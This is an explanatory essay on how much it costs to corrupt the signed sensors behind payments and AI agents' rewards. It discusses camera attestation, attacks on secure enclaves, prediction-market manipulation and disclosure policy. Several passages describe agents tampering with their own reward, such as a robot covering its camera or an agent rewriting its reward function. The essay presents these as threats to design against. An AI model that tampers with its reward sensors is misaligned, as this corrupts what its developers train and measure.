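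Large processors already work this way. NVIDIA fuses a private key into its Blackwell chips during manufacture, and a remote service checks their signed evidence against known-good values before a protected program receives any secrets.

### From phones to news cameras

*I Am a Sensor and I Approve This Message* (Saroiu and Wolman, 2010) proposed trusted sensors for phones because users could easily invent a location or alter a photo. One design needs only a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip found in many computers. A small isolated program reads the sensor and has the TPM sign the result. The other design builds the signing into the sensor itself, which protects more of the measurement chain but requires new hardware. Their patent, *Trusted sensors* (2014), adds a way to combine readings. A website could accept a signed photo and a signed location as a pair if the same chip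 signed both within, say, five seconds.

Liu, Saroiu and colleagues, in *Software Abstractions for Trusted Sensors* (2012), built a working version for satellite positioning and explained why a signature on the bare reading isn't enough. Some receivers have a mode that simulates a location, so the signature has to cover the receiver's settings too. Cropping a photo also invalidates its signature, even when the person cropping it is honest. They solve this by attesting the program that does the cropping.

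A camera's signature protects an image only until it reaches the classifier that turns it into a reward point, so the owner also needs to attest the classifier and the reward program. The verifier can then detect changes to either. For example, it would detect the update that Everitt and colleagues' hypothetical agent sends itself to change its reward function.

Signed images are now in commercial use in news photography. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for attaching a signed record of origin and later edits to a file. In May 2026, Canon (2026) announced a C2PA system for news organisations that issues certificates, applies trusted timestamps and verifies an image's history. It supports two cameras, the EOS R1 and the EOS R5 Mark II.

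### A signed picture of a staged scene

Suppose a hotel pays a cleaning firm for each room cleaned and requires a signed photograph of each finished room. The firm cleans one room and photographs it ten times, with a different number card on the table each time. All ten photographs are new, unaltered and correctly signed, but nine of them are false evidence.

| Claim about a photograph | What a valid signature shows |
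|---|---|
| Nobody altered the file after signing | True, unless somebody forged the signature or stole the key |
| The hotel's approved camera took it | Something with that camera's key signed it |
| Approved software produced it | True if the signature covers a software measurement and the software has no exploitable flaw |
| It is recent | The camera signed it after the verifier sent the challenge |
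| It shows room 12 | Nothing |
| Room 12 is clean | Nothing |

A timestamp from an independent service would show that the photograph existed by a certain time. Together with the challenge, it would place the signing between two known times. This still wouldn't identify the room, and a signed location wouldn't distinguish between two rooms on the same corridor.

Liu and colleagues explicitly exclude such deception from what their system protects against. Their example is a lighter held next to a temperature sensor, which produces a genuine reading of hot air. A signature could make matters worse if the hotel took it as proof of cleaning and stopped inspecting rooms.

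### The cheapest way past a signature

An attacker facing a signed sensor can make the device sign something false, forge or steal its credential, or deceive the sensor from outside. The cost to corrupt the reading is the cost of the cheapest option. The table's prices for a false placement in the warehouse are invented, except the outsider's $4,900 for the dummy parcel, which comes from the earlier example. Each additional dummy costs $1,400 in labour and expected penalty.

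| Method | First false placement | Each further one |
|---|---|---|
| Make the camera sign a false image | $20,000 | $50 |
| Steal the camera's key | $8,000 | $0 |
| Use a dummy parcel | $4,900 | $1,400 |

If an attacker could send a false message over an unsigned cable for $200, adding signatures raises the attacker's cost to $4,900. Using a better chip that raises the cost of stealing the key to $100,000 would not further increase the cost for an attacker who wants a single false placement.

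The chip matters a great deal to an attacker who wants many false readings. Stealing the key costs $8,000, less than the $9,100 for four dummy placements. Over the 5,040 attempts in the drawer-opening robot's training run, dummy parcels would cost about $7 million, while the key would still cost $8,000. The key stays useful until somebody revokes its certificate. If the manufacturer put the same key in every camera of that model, one theft would work against all of them.

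### Nikon's withdrawn certificates

On August 27, 2025, Nikon launched a service that added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera to make images more credible (Nikon, 2025). Adam Horshack, a photographer, soon showed that the camera would put a valid signature on an image that should not have received one. Nikon confirmed a fault on September 4 and suspended the service. Later that month, it told registered users that it would stop issuing certificates (PetaPixel, *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, 2025). It also decided to revoke every certificate it had issued (Digital Camera World, *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*).

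A genuine Nikon camera signed the image with its own key, so nobody had to steal a key or break the cryptography. The camera was on general sale, and an attentive user found the flaw within days. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* describes the flaw as one Nikon can't simply close.

Revocation means publishing a list of certificates that verifiers should no longer accept. It works only if the software that checks a picture consults the list, and a camera maker doesn't control all of that software. Photographers who had never misused the camera also lost their certificates, because a signature made through the flaw looks the same as a legitimate one.

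If a thief takes a signing key on a known date, independent timestamps can show which readings were signed before the theft, so those readings can still be trusted. Timestamps would have helped little in Nikon's case because the flaw was already in the launch version.

Revoking a certificate doesn't undo what an agent has already learned from false rewards. The developer would have to go back to a version of the agent saved before the first doubtful reading and retrain it from there. That is possible only if the training records show which key signed which reading.

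### Cheap attacks on expensive processors

An owner who wants to attest the reward program as well as the camera will probably run the program on a processor with a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that is supposed to stay private even from someone who controls the rest of the machine. The environment can also produce a signed attestation of the program running inside it. Intel sells this protection as SGX and TDX, AMD as SEV-SNP, and Nvidia as Confidential Computing.

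In autumn 2025 researchers published three physical attacks on this hardware: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. The hardware for Battering RAM costs less than €50, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop the attack. WireTap needed less than $1,000 of second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* also puts the cost of TEE.fail below $1,000. Intel (Intel, 2025; *TEE.fail*, 2025) and AMD (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025; *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025) have both responded.

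| Attack | Equipment | Affected products | Makers' replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon; AMD SEV-SNP | Both: out of scope. Intel: a mode on newer processors helps. AMD: no repair planned |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP; Nvidia Confidential Computing, through stolen keys | Intel and AMD: out of scope. AMD: no repair planned |

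The newer Intel processors that offer extra protection against Battering RAM are among those that TEE.fail affects.

Expert labor would add to these prices, and all three attacks need physical access to the server. The most serious result for attestation is that the researchers obtained its signing keys. Some of those keys came from fully updated machines in trusted status, according to the TEE.fail team (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). A verifier would therefore have had no reason to reject evidence signed with them.

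The makers' replies make sense for a guarded data centre but are less reassuring when the party with a motive to cheat owns the building. A warehouse firm paid per placement can open its own server cabinet at any time. TEE.fail takes about three minutes and also requires control of the machine's operating system, according to a report quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), but the owner normally has that control too. Goodin's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) raises a similar objection about remote sites, where physical access is one of the main threats.

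Intel advises anyone relying on an attestation to find out how well the machine is physically protected. It adds that owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. A client could therefore require the reward program to run on a machine in the client's own building.

Intel and AMD issued software fixes for an earlier attack by the Battering RAM team, but TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the abstract of a May talk, reports that about $50 of hardware defeats those fixes. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, another 2026 attack, which lets a malicious cloud provider forge AMD's attestation reports.

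In August, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) listed updates against a different physical attack, which AMD chose to fix even though it considered it out of scope. A manufacturer's scope statement therefore does not reliably predict what it will fix.

None of these experiments involved a camera or a meter. They set an upper limit on the cost of corrupting a reward only when this kind of processor handles the readings and the attacker can reach it.

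### Enclosures that show or punish entry

The TPM specification doesn't require a tamper-proof chip, as Liu and colleagues point out, so physical protection often has to come from the box around the chip. A TPM inside an unlocked meter is a weak defence against someone with tools and time.

A tamper-evident enclosure leaves a sign that somebody has opened it, such as a broken seal. Nobody sees the sign until the next inspection, so it doesn't protect readings taken before then. Johnston's team also defeated every seal it studied. Other enclosures detect the opening and erase the private key. The device can then no longer sign, so the verifier can detect the tampering at the next reading.

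Erasing the key when someone forces the lid makes false readings harder to produce, but it also lets anyone stop the readings by forcing the lid. Knocks and dead batteries can also erase keys by accident. If this happened to 1 percent of 1,000 sensors each year and each repair visit cost $200, the owner would pay $2,000 a year for false alarms.

*Trusted Sensors for Participatory Sensing and IoT Applications* (Haider, Höberl and Rinner, 2016) bases its design on physically unclonable functions, which use tiny random differences between chips that make each chip respond differently to the same input. A device can derive its key from that response when needed, so there is no stored key to steal while the power is off. Tampering with the chip tends to change the response, which destroys the key.

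### When forging a signature becomes cheap

Forging a signature normally costs so much that an attacker would choose almost any other method. That cost is based on the best published forging method, so it is an upper bound, like the price of a demonstrated attack. A mathematical discovery can lower it at once for every device that uses the same algorithm.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that an AI model had found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a candidate for a new signature standard. The attack did not affect any system in use. The model took about 60 hours to find it, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

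A more serious announcement came on December 5, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so the owner of a signed sensor can't tell from the statement whether its signatures are at risk. They reported no immediate threat to the public and said the findings don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027.

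The post-quantum standards could weaken later too. Separate research by Anthropic lowered the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices, a type of mathematics behind some of the standards, but found no practical consequences for today's systems. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that US guidance left those standards unchanged.

In the warehouse example, if the cost of forging fell to $6,000, an attacker who wants one false placement would still use the dummy parcel because it is cheaper. If the cost of forging fell to $500, the cost to corrupt would drop from $4,900 to $500, and further false readings would cost almost nothing. Forgery can't change rewards that an agent has already received, but someone could use it to fabricate old readings for an audit. A copy of the original readings held by another party would expose the fabrication.

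Otto (2026) concludes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that being able to change algorithms matters more than trusting any one of them. Many sensors lack that ability. A water meter installed in 2026 might stay in the ground for 15 years, but a US executive order requires federal agencies to move the signatures on their most important systems to post-quantum methods by 2031. If the meter can't accept a new algorithm remotely, someone has to visit it. If each visit cost $150, an invented figure, visiting 10,000 meters would cost $1.5 million, excluding any new hardware.

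### Attesting a thousand cheap thermometers

A security chip such as a TPM adds proportionally far more to the price of a $5 thermometer than to that of a $6,000 camera. Hu, Tan and colleagues added a standard TPM to a wireless sensor node and argue in *Toward Trusted Wireless Sensor Networks* that the whole system remains low-cost. Haider and colleagues think a TPM may be uneconomical for low-end sensors. Both can be right because a wireless node costs more than the simplest sensors. The owner also has to register each key, keep the list of approved software up to date and run a verifier. The protocol in *A TPM-enabled Remote Attestation Protocol* lets sensor nodes check one another's software, which spreads some of this work across the network.

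Suppose an owner has 1,000 thermometers that cost $5 each. A chip adds $6 per thermometer, and a gateway that signs for 50 thermometers costs $60. These prices are also invented.

| Arrangement | Cost of signing | What stays unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| A chip in every thermometer | $6,000 | The air around each thermometer |
| A gateway for every 50 thermometers | $1,200 | The air, and the wires to the gateway |
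| Chips in 100 of the thermometers | $600 | The air, and 900 unsigned readings |

The gateway saves $4,800, but anyone who steals its key can falsify 50 readings at once. Signing only 100 thermometers works better if each unsigned one has a signed neighbour that should read about the same, because the software can then check whether the two disagree.

Chips in all 1,000 thermometers would stop an attacker on the network from falsifying every reading for little more than the price of falsifying one, but they wouldn't stop somebody from warming the air around a thermometer.

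## Publishing the figure and acting on it

A buyer comparing signed and unsigned thermometers can find out what each type costs to install, but not what it would cost someone to corrupt it. A preliminary search found no AI developer, robot maker or evaluator that publishes a cost to corrupt for the sensors behind its agents' rewards. The search was not exhaustive, and companies may keep such estimates private.

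Official guidance leaves operators to estimate the cost of corrupting a sensor. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from several other countries issued joint principles for using AI in industrial control systems. Under the principles, operators should keep people responsible for decisions and make sure the plant can keep running safely if the AI fails. Operators who follow them still have to decide how far to trust each sensor the AI depends on.

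### What a disclosure should contain

A cost figure is useful only if it is stated with the conditions under which it holds. The example below describes the factory flow meter from the earlier estimate, and all its entries are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sensor | Flow meter that supplies a control agent's reward; ten identical meters in use |
| False reading | 20 percent too low for one week |
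| Attacker | An outsider with no keys, passwords or inside help |
| Chance of getting caught | 5 to 20 percent |
| Cheapest known attack, first meter | $12,000 to $63,000 |
| Each further meter | $3,500 to $13,000 |
| Tester | An independent laboratory, paid by the factory, which spent 200 hours |
| Test date | September 2026 |
| Routes excluded | Bribing staff; changing the flow itself; anything the agent could do |
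| Expiry | March 2027, or earlier if the meter's software changes |

The excluded attack routes can matter more than the price, since bribing a maintenance worker may cost less than any attack the laboratory tried. Readers can also see from the same row that nobody tested the agent, which has no travel costs and can't be fined.

The disclosure includes an entry for further meters because an attacker can reuse most of the work done on the first. It names the tester because makers tend to overestimate how hard their own products are to defeat, as Johnston found with seals. The figure expires after only six months because most of the cost is desk work, which AI is making cheaper.

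### The argument for publishing

Publishing the cost of corrupting a sensor would give buyers information that data sheets leave out. A flow meter's data sheet gives its accuracy, which describes how the meter behaves when nobody interferes with it. Of two meters accurate to half a percent, one could cost $500 to corrupt and the other $50,000. A buyer who wants to base payments or an agent's reward on one of them can't tell from the data sheets which is harder to corrupt.

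A published figure could mislead the same buyer, who may read "$12,000" on a label as a guarantee that no attack costs less. The figure is only the cost of the cheapest attack found so far, and adding the words "cheapest known attack" helps only readers who notice them.

An old figure is still partly useful. If nobody has repaired the weakness and the attack has only become cheaper, $12,000 remains an upper bound on its cost two years later. A buyer with $20,000 at stake can still conclude that the meter is unsafe, but the figure should no longer reassure a buyer with $5,000 at stake.

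Publication could also change what makers build. A maker that spends an extra $50 to protect each meter has to charge more than a rival whose meter looks just as good. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using the market for used cars. Buyers who can't recognise a good car won't pay extra for one, so owners of good cars stop selling them. A published figure would let buyers compare meters and give the maker a chance to earn back the $50.

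However, makers might then improve the figure without improving the meter. Volkswagen did an extreme version of this with diesel software that ran the pollution controls fully only during official tests. A sensor maker could legally do something milder, such as strengthening only the parts that a laboratory always attacks. Testers can make this harder by choosing their own methods and buying meters from shops instead of accepting samples from the maker.

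Publishing the figure achieves little unless buyers act on it. Some evidence from restaurants suggests they would. In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that restaurants' revenue then became more sensitive to hygiene and that inspection scores rose. They also reported fewer hospital admissions for food poisoning, but a 2019 reanalysis by Daniel Ho and colleagues found no good evidence of that effect.

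The buyer of a sensor may gain from a false reading, unlike a diner, who eats the food they buy. For example, a warehouse firm that bills its client per placement might prefer a scale that is easy to fool, and a published figure would help it find one. Ratings are therefore likely to work best when a client, insurer or regulator sets a minimum rating, as the payment card industry does for terminals.

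### What attackers learn from a figure

Attackers can use a published price to decide which sensors are worth their time, even if the method is not published. Someone who assumes that corrupting the flow meter would cost $100,000 has little reason to look for a way to do it until a laboratory announces that it can be done for $12,000.

The study of Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract shows how publication can help both defenders and attackers. Dai and colleagues posted their first version on June 30, 2026, and Bloomberg reported on it on July 15. On July 30 Polymarket announced that it would settle the contract on an average price, and it made the change on August 7. The publicity may well have prompted the change, although the order of events doesn't prove it. In the more than five weeks between the study's publication and the change, anyone could also read when a burst of orders was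 most likely to pay off.

Security researchers often tell the manufacturer about a flaw first and publish it after a delay, commonly 90 days. The delay helps if the manufacturer can send out a fix in that time, but it helps much less if a technician would have to visit 10,000 water meters one by one.

Publishing a broad band without the method also gives attackers less information. But a band of $10,000 to $100,000 would cover both the specimen's whole range and a meter that costs $90,000 to corrupt, so a buyer with $40,000 at stake would learn almost nothing from it. Bands also weaken the incentive for makers to improve their meters. If a meter already costs $10,500 to corrupt, its maker gets no better published figure for adding protection until that cost reaches $100,000.

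For installed sensors that are hard to repair, the best compromise is probably to give the full figure confidentially to the people who rely on them and publish only a range. The case for publishing the full figure is stronger for products still on sale, because buyers can choose another model and the maker can change the design.

### Capping what depends on one sensor

The most direct use of the figure is to limit how much anyone can gain from a false reading. As before, an attack costs *F* to develop and *m* for each use. If *N* meters share the weakness and the attacker gains *G* from each, no number of them is profitable to attack as long as

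*G* ≤ *m* + *F*/*N*.

At the low end of the specimen, *F* is $8,500 and *m* is $3,500. The cap is $4,350 for each of the ten meters, though it would be $12,000 if there were only one. The factory should not let an outsider gain more than $4,350 by falsifying one meter's readings for a week. If other companies use the same model and the attacker could profit from their meters too, *N* is larger and the cap falls toward $3,500.

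A cautious owner would set the cap lower still, because somebody may find a cheaper attack, and would recalculate it whenever expertise gets cheaper.

An owner who needs to let more than the capped amount depend on a reading can add a different kind of sensor. For example, the factory could also record each pump's electricity use and accept a flow reading only if it is consistent with that record. If falsifying each electricity reading cost a further $5,000, and no single intervention could falsify both readings, the cap would rise to $9,350.

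When a payment is larger than the cost of corrupting the sensor, the owner can hold the payment and send somebody to check the reading. A $200 inspection is too expensive to do for every reading, but worth it for the few that decide a $50,000 payment.

### Prediction markets as a working example

Prediction markets are the closest working example, because large sums can depend on a single published number and some operators have already changed their rules in response. Polymarket's Bitcoin contract originally settled on the price at one instant. That price came from Chainlink, which combines data from many exchanges using weighted averages and medians. An attacker who pushed the price far enough on Binance alone could still change the combined price, because traders who profit from price gaps keep the exchanges within a few hundredths of a percent of one another.

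Dai and colleagues classed a window as manipulated if its burst of orders in the last ten seconds ranked among the most unusual 10 percent. When traders had given an outcome at least a 90 percent chance just before the close and the burst went against it, that outcome lost 34 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent in normal windows. A large innocent order could also overturn a result, so the 34 percent measures how exposed the contract was, not how often somebody cheated. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the windows classed as manipulated.

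After Polymarket began averaging the price over 60 seconds, a burst of orders against the favourite made little difference: the favourite lost 2.5 percent of the time, compared with 2.0 percent in normal windows. Dai and colleagues found little sign that manipulators had adapted by spreading their orders over the full minute. Even without averaging, a longer contract gave some protection. Orders rose by about 7 percent in the last ten seconds before Polymarket's 15-minute contract settled, compared with 50 percent for the five-minute contract.

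#### Making voters risk what they could gain

Some bets, such as whether two governments have signed an agreement, can't be settled with a price feed. For these, Polymarket lets people propose an answer, and holders of a digital token called UMA vote if somebody disputes it. In March 2025 this process settled on "Yes" for a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal, although no qualifying agreement existed. The market had seen about $7 million in trading.

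Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, propose that any group of voters able to force a false result must risk at least as much as it could gain. If the group needs a share *α* of the votes and could gain *π*, the stakes behind the vote must total at least

*π*/*α*.

UMA's threshold is 65 percent, so a market with a possible gain of $65,000 would need $100,000 in stakes. A group that controlled the vote would have at least $65,000 to lose. Voters may use the same stake in several markets, but the rule limits the total that stake can cover. A voter with $100,000 couldn't be the only backer of two markets that each need $60,000.

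Liu and colleagues checked the rule against 3,029 past disputes. In 24, the required stake was larger than everything UMA's voters had available. Under their proposal, a trusted reviewer would decide such markets instead of the voters. For 99 percent of the others, a total reward of about $120 would have attracted enough voters, assuming that checking the answer costs each voter $1 on average.

The guarantee assumes that somebody reports every false result in time, that the reviewer always punishes the right voters, and that the questions have clear answers. Liu and colleagues estimate the possible gain from the money staked in the disputed market, so their estimate leaves out profits made elsewhere, such as an insurance payment triggered by the same result.

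The rule protects against dishonest voters but not against a corrupted sensor. If a contract pays according to a station's official temperature and somebody has warmed the thermometer, honest voters will confirm the false reading and keep their stakes.

#### The US rule on contracts

US law already allows a regulated exchange to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". In *Prediction Markets* (2026), a notice about possible new rules, the federal regulator (the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, or CFTC) asked the public how it should decide whether a contract meets that standard. One way would be to compare the cost of corrupting a sensor with the money that depends on its reading.

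An exchange can currently certify that its own contract complies and list it as soon as one business day after the CFTC receives the certificate. Exchanges certified about 1,600 event contracts in 2025, up from an average of about five a year from 2006 to 2020, so reviewing each one in detail would take far more work than it once did. The CFTC can ask for evidence that a contract complies "on an initial and continuing basis", according to its *Economic Requirements Interpretative Statement*. A cost estimate with an expiry date would fit that wording.

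CFTC staff have also objected to certificates that use one template to cover many possible contracts. Markets Media's *CFTC Advises on Self Certification of Event Contract Series* reports that such templates make it hard to tell whether the exchange has properly evaluated its data sources. In a March 2026 advisory, staff drew attention to contracts that depend on the actions of one person or a small group, such as a referee, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*. A contract that depends on one thermometer has a similar weakness.

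The law also requires exchanges to limit or monitor speculators' positions where necessary to reduce the threat of manipulation. A position limit works like the cap on the flow meter, but only if the exchange knows who its customers are. Under a limit of $1,000 per trader, someone with 20 accounts in different names could still bet $20,000. An attacker could also spread bets over several contracts that use the same reading, and the CFTC's notice includes a question about how to add up positions in similar contracts.

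#### Kalshi's new weather data

On August 14, 2026, the US exchange Kalshi began settling certain weather markets, including one on New York City's daily high, on data from The Weather Company instead of the National Weather Service, according to Gil's *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (2026). Claims Journal's *Kalshi Weather Odds Are Coming to a Weather App Near You* (2026) reports that The Weather Company compares readings with nearby stations and weather models and screens out physically implausible values. Its system uses government observations and data from more than 400,000 personal weather stations.

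These checks would probably have caught the Paris jumps, which no other station in the area recorded. They would be less likely to catch a rise of half a degree, which could still move the day's high into a different range and decide a bet. The personal stations provide many more readings to compare, but each is easy for its owner to tamper with. An outsider can't tell whether these stations raise or lower the cost of producing a false result without knowing how much weight the system gives them.

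The Weather Company can also earn a fee when its readers open Kalshi accounts through its links, as Gil notes, so it has an interest in the amount of betting, though not in any particular temperature. Kalshi's weather and climate trading is on course for $1.1 billion a year, so the possible gain from a false reading may grow even if the thermometers stay the same. An exchange that set a cap when a market opened would have to recheck the cap as the market grew.

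### When the gain is reward and not cash

An agent's gain from a false reading can't be measured in dollars. A developer can multiply every reward by ten without changing which behaviour the agent prefers, so comparing a gain of 50 points with an attack cost of $12,000 is meaningless. The developer has to compare how much reward the agent gains by tampering and how much it gives up.

The developer's job is easier than an exchange's in one respect, because the developer writes the reward function and can cap how much one sensor contributes. Météo-France had no control over how much people bet on its thermometer. Suppose the warehouse robot loses five points in the time it takes to cover its camera. If the software caps the extra reward from that camera at four points per shift, and the robot has to cover the camera again each shift, tampering lowers its total.

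Capping the reward an agent can get by tampering doesn't help if the agent loses almost nothing by doing it. Metoyer's agents had such a cap, yet most of them failed the task until each reset carried a large enough penalty.

Averaging is also less useful against an agent. Polymarket's 60-second average worked because pushing the Bitcoin price for a whole minute takes much more money than pushing it for ten seconds. A robot that has covered its camera can leave it covered all day without further effort, so a longer average may not deter it. A second kind of sensor still helps if the robot can't reach it or can't corrupt its readings in the same way.

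Just as automatic settlement can be refused, doubtful readings can be kept out of training until somebody has checked them. The developer could let the robot keep working but hold back the rewards from any shift in which the camera and the scale disagree. The rewards have to be held back before the training update.

Dollar figures still matter when an outsider wants to change what the agent learns. The outsider profits from the agent's later behaviour, and that profit can be much larger than any payment tied to the sensor. A rival that spends $12,000 corrupting one flow meter might gain $200,000 in business if the factory's agent learns to run the plant badly. A cap based only on the payments that depend on the meter would not account for that gain.
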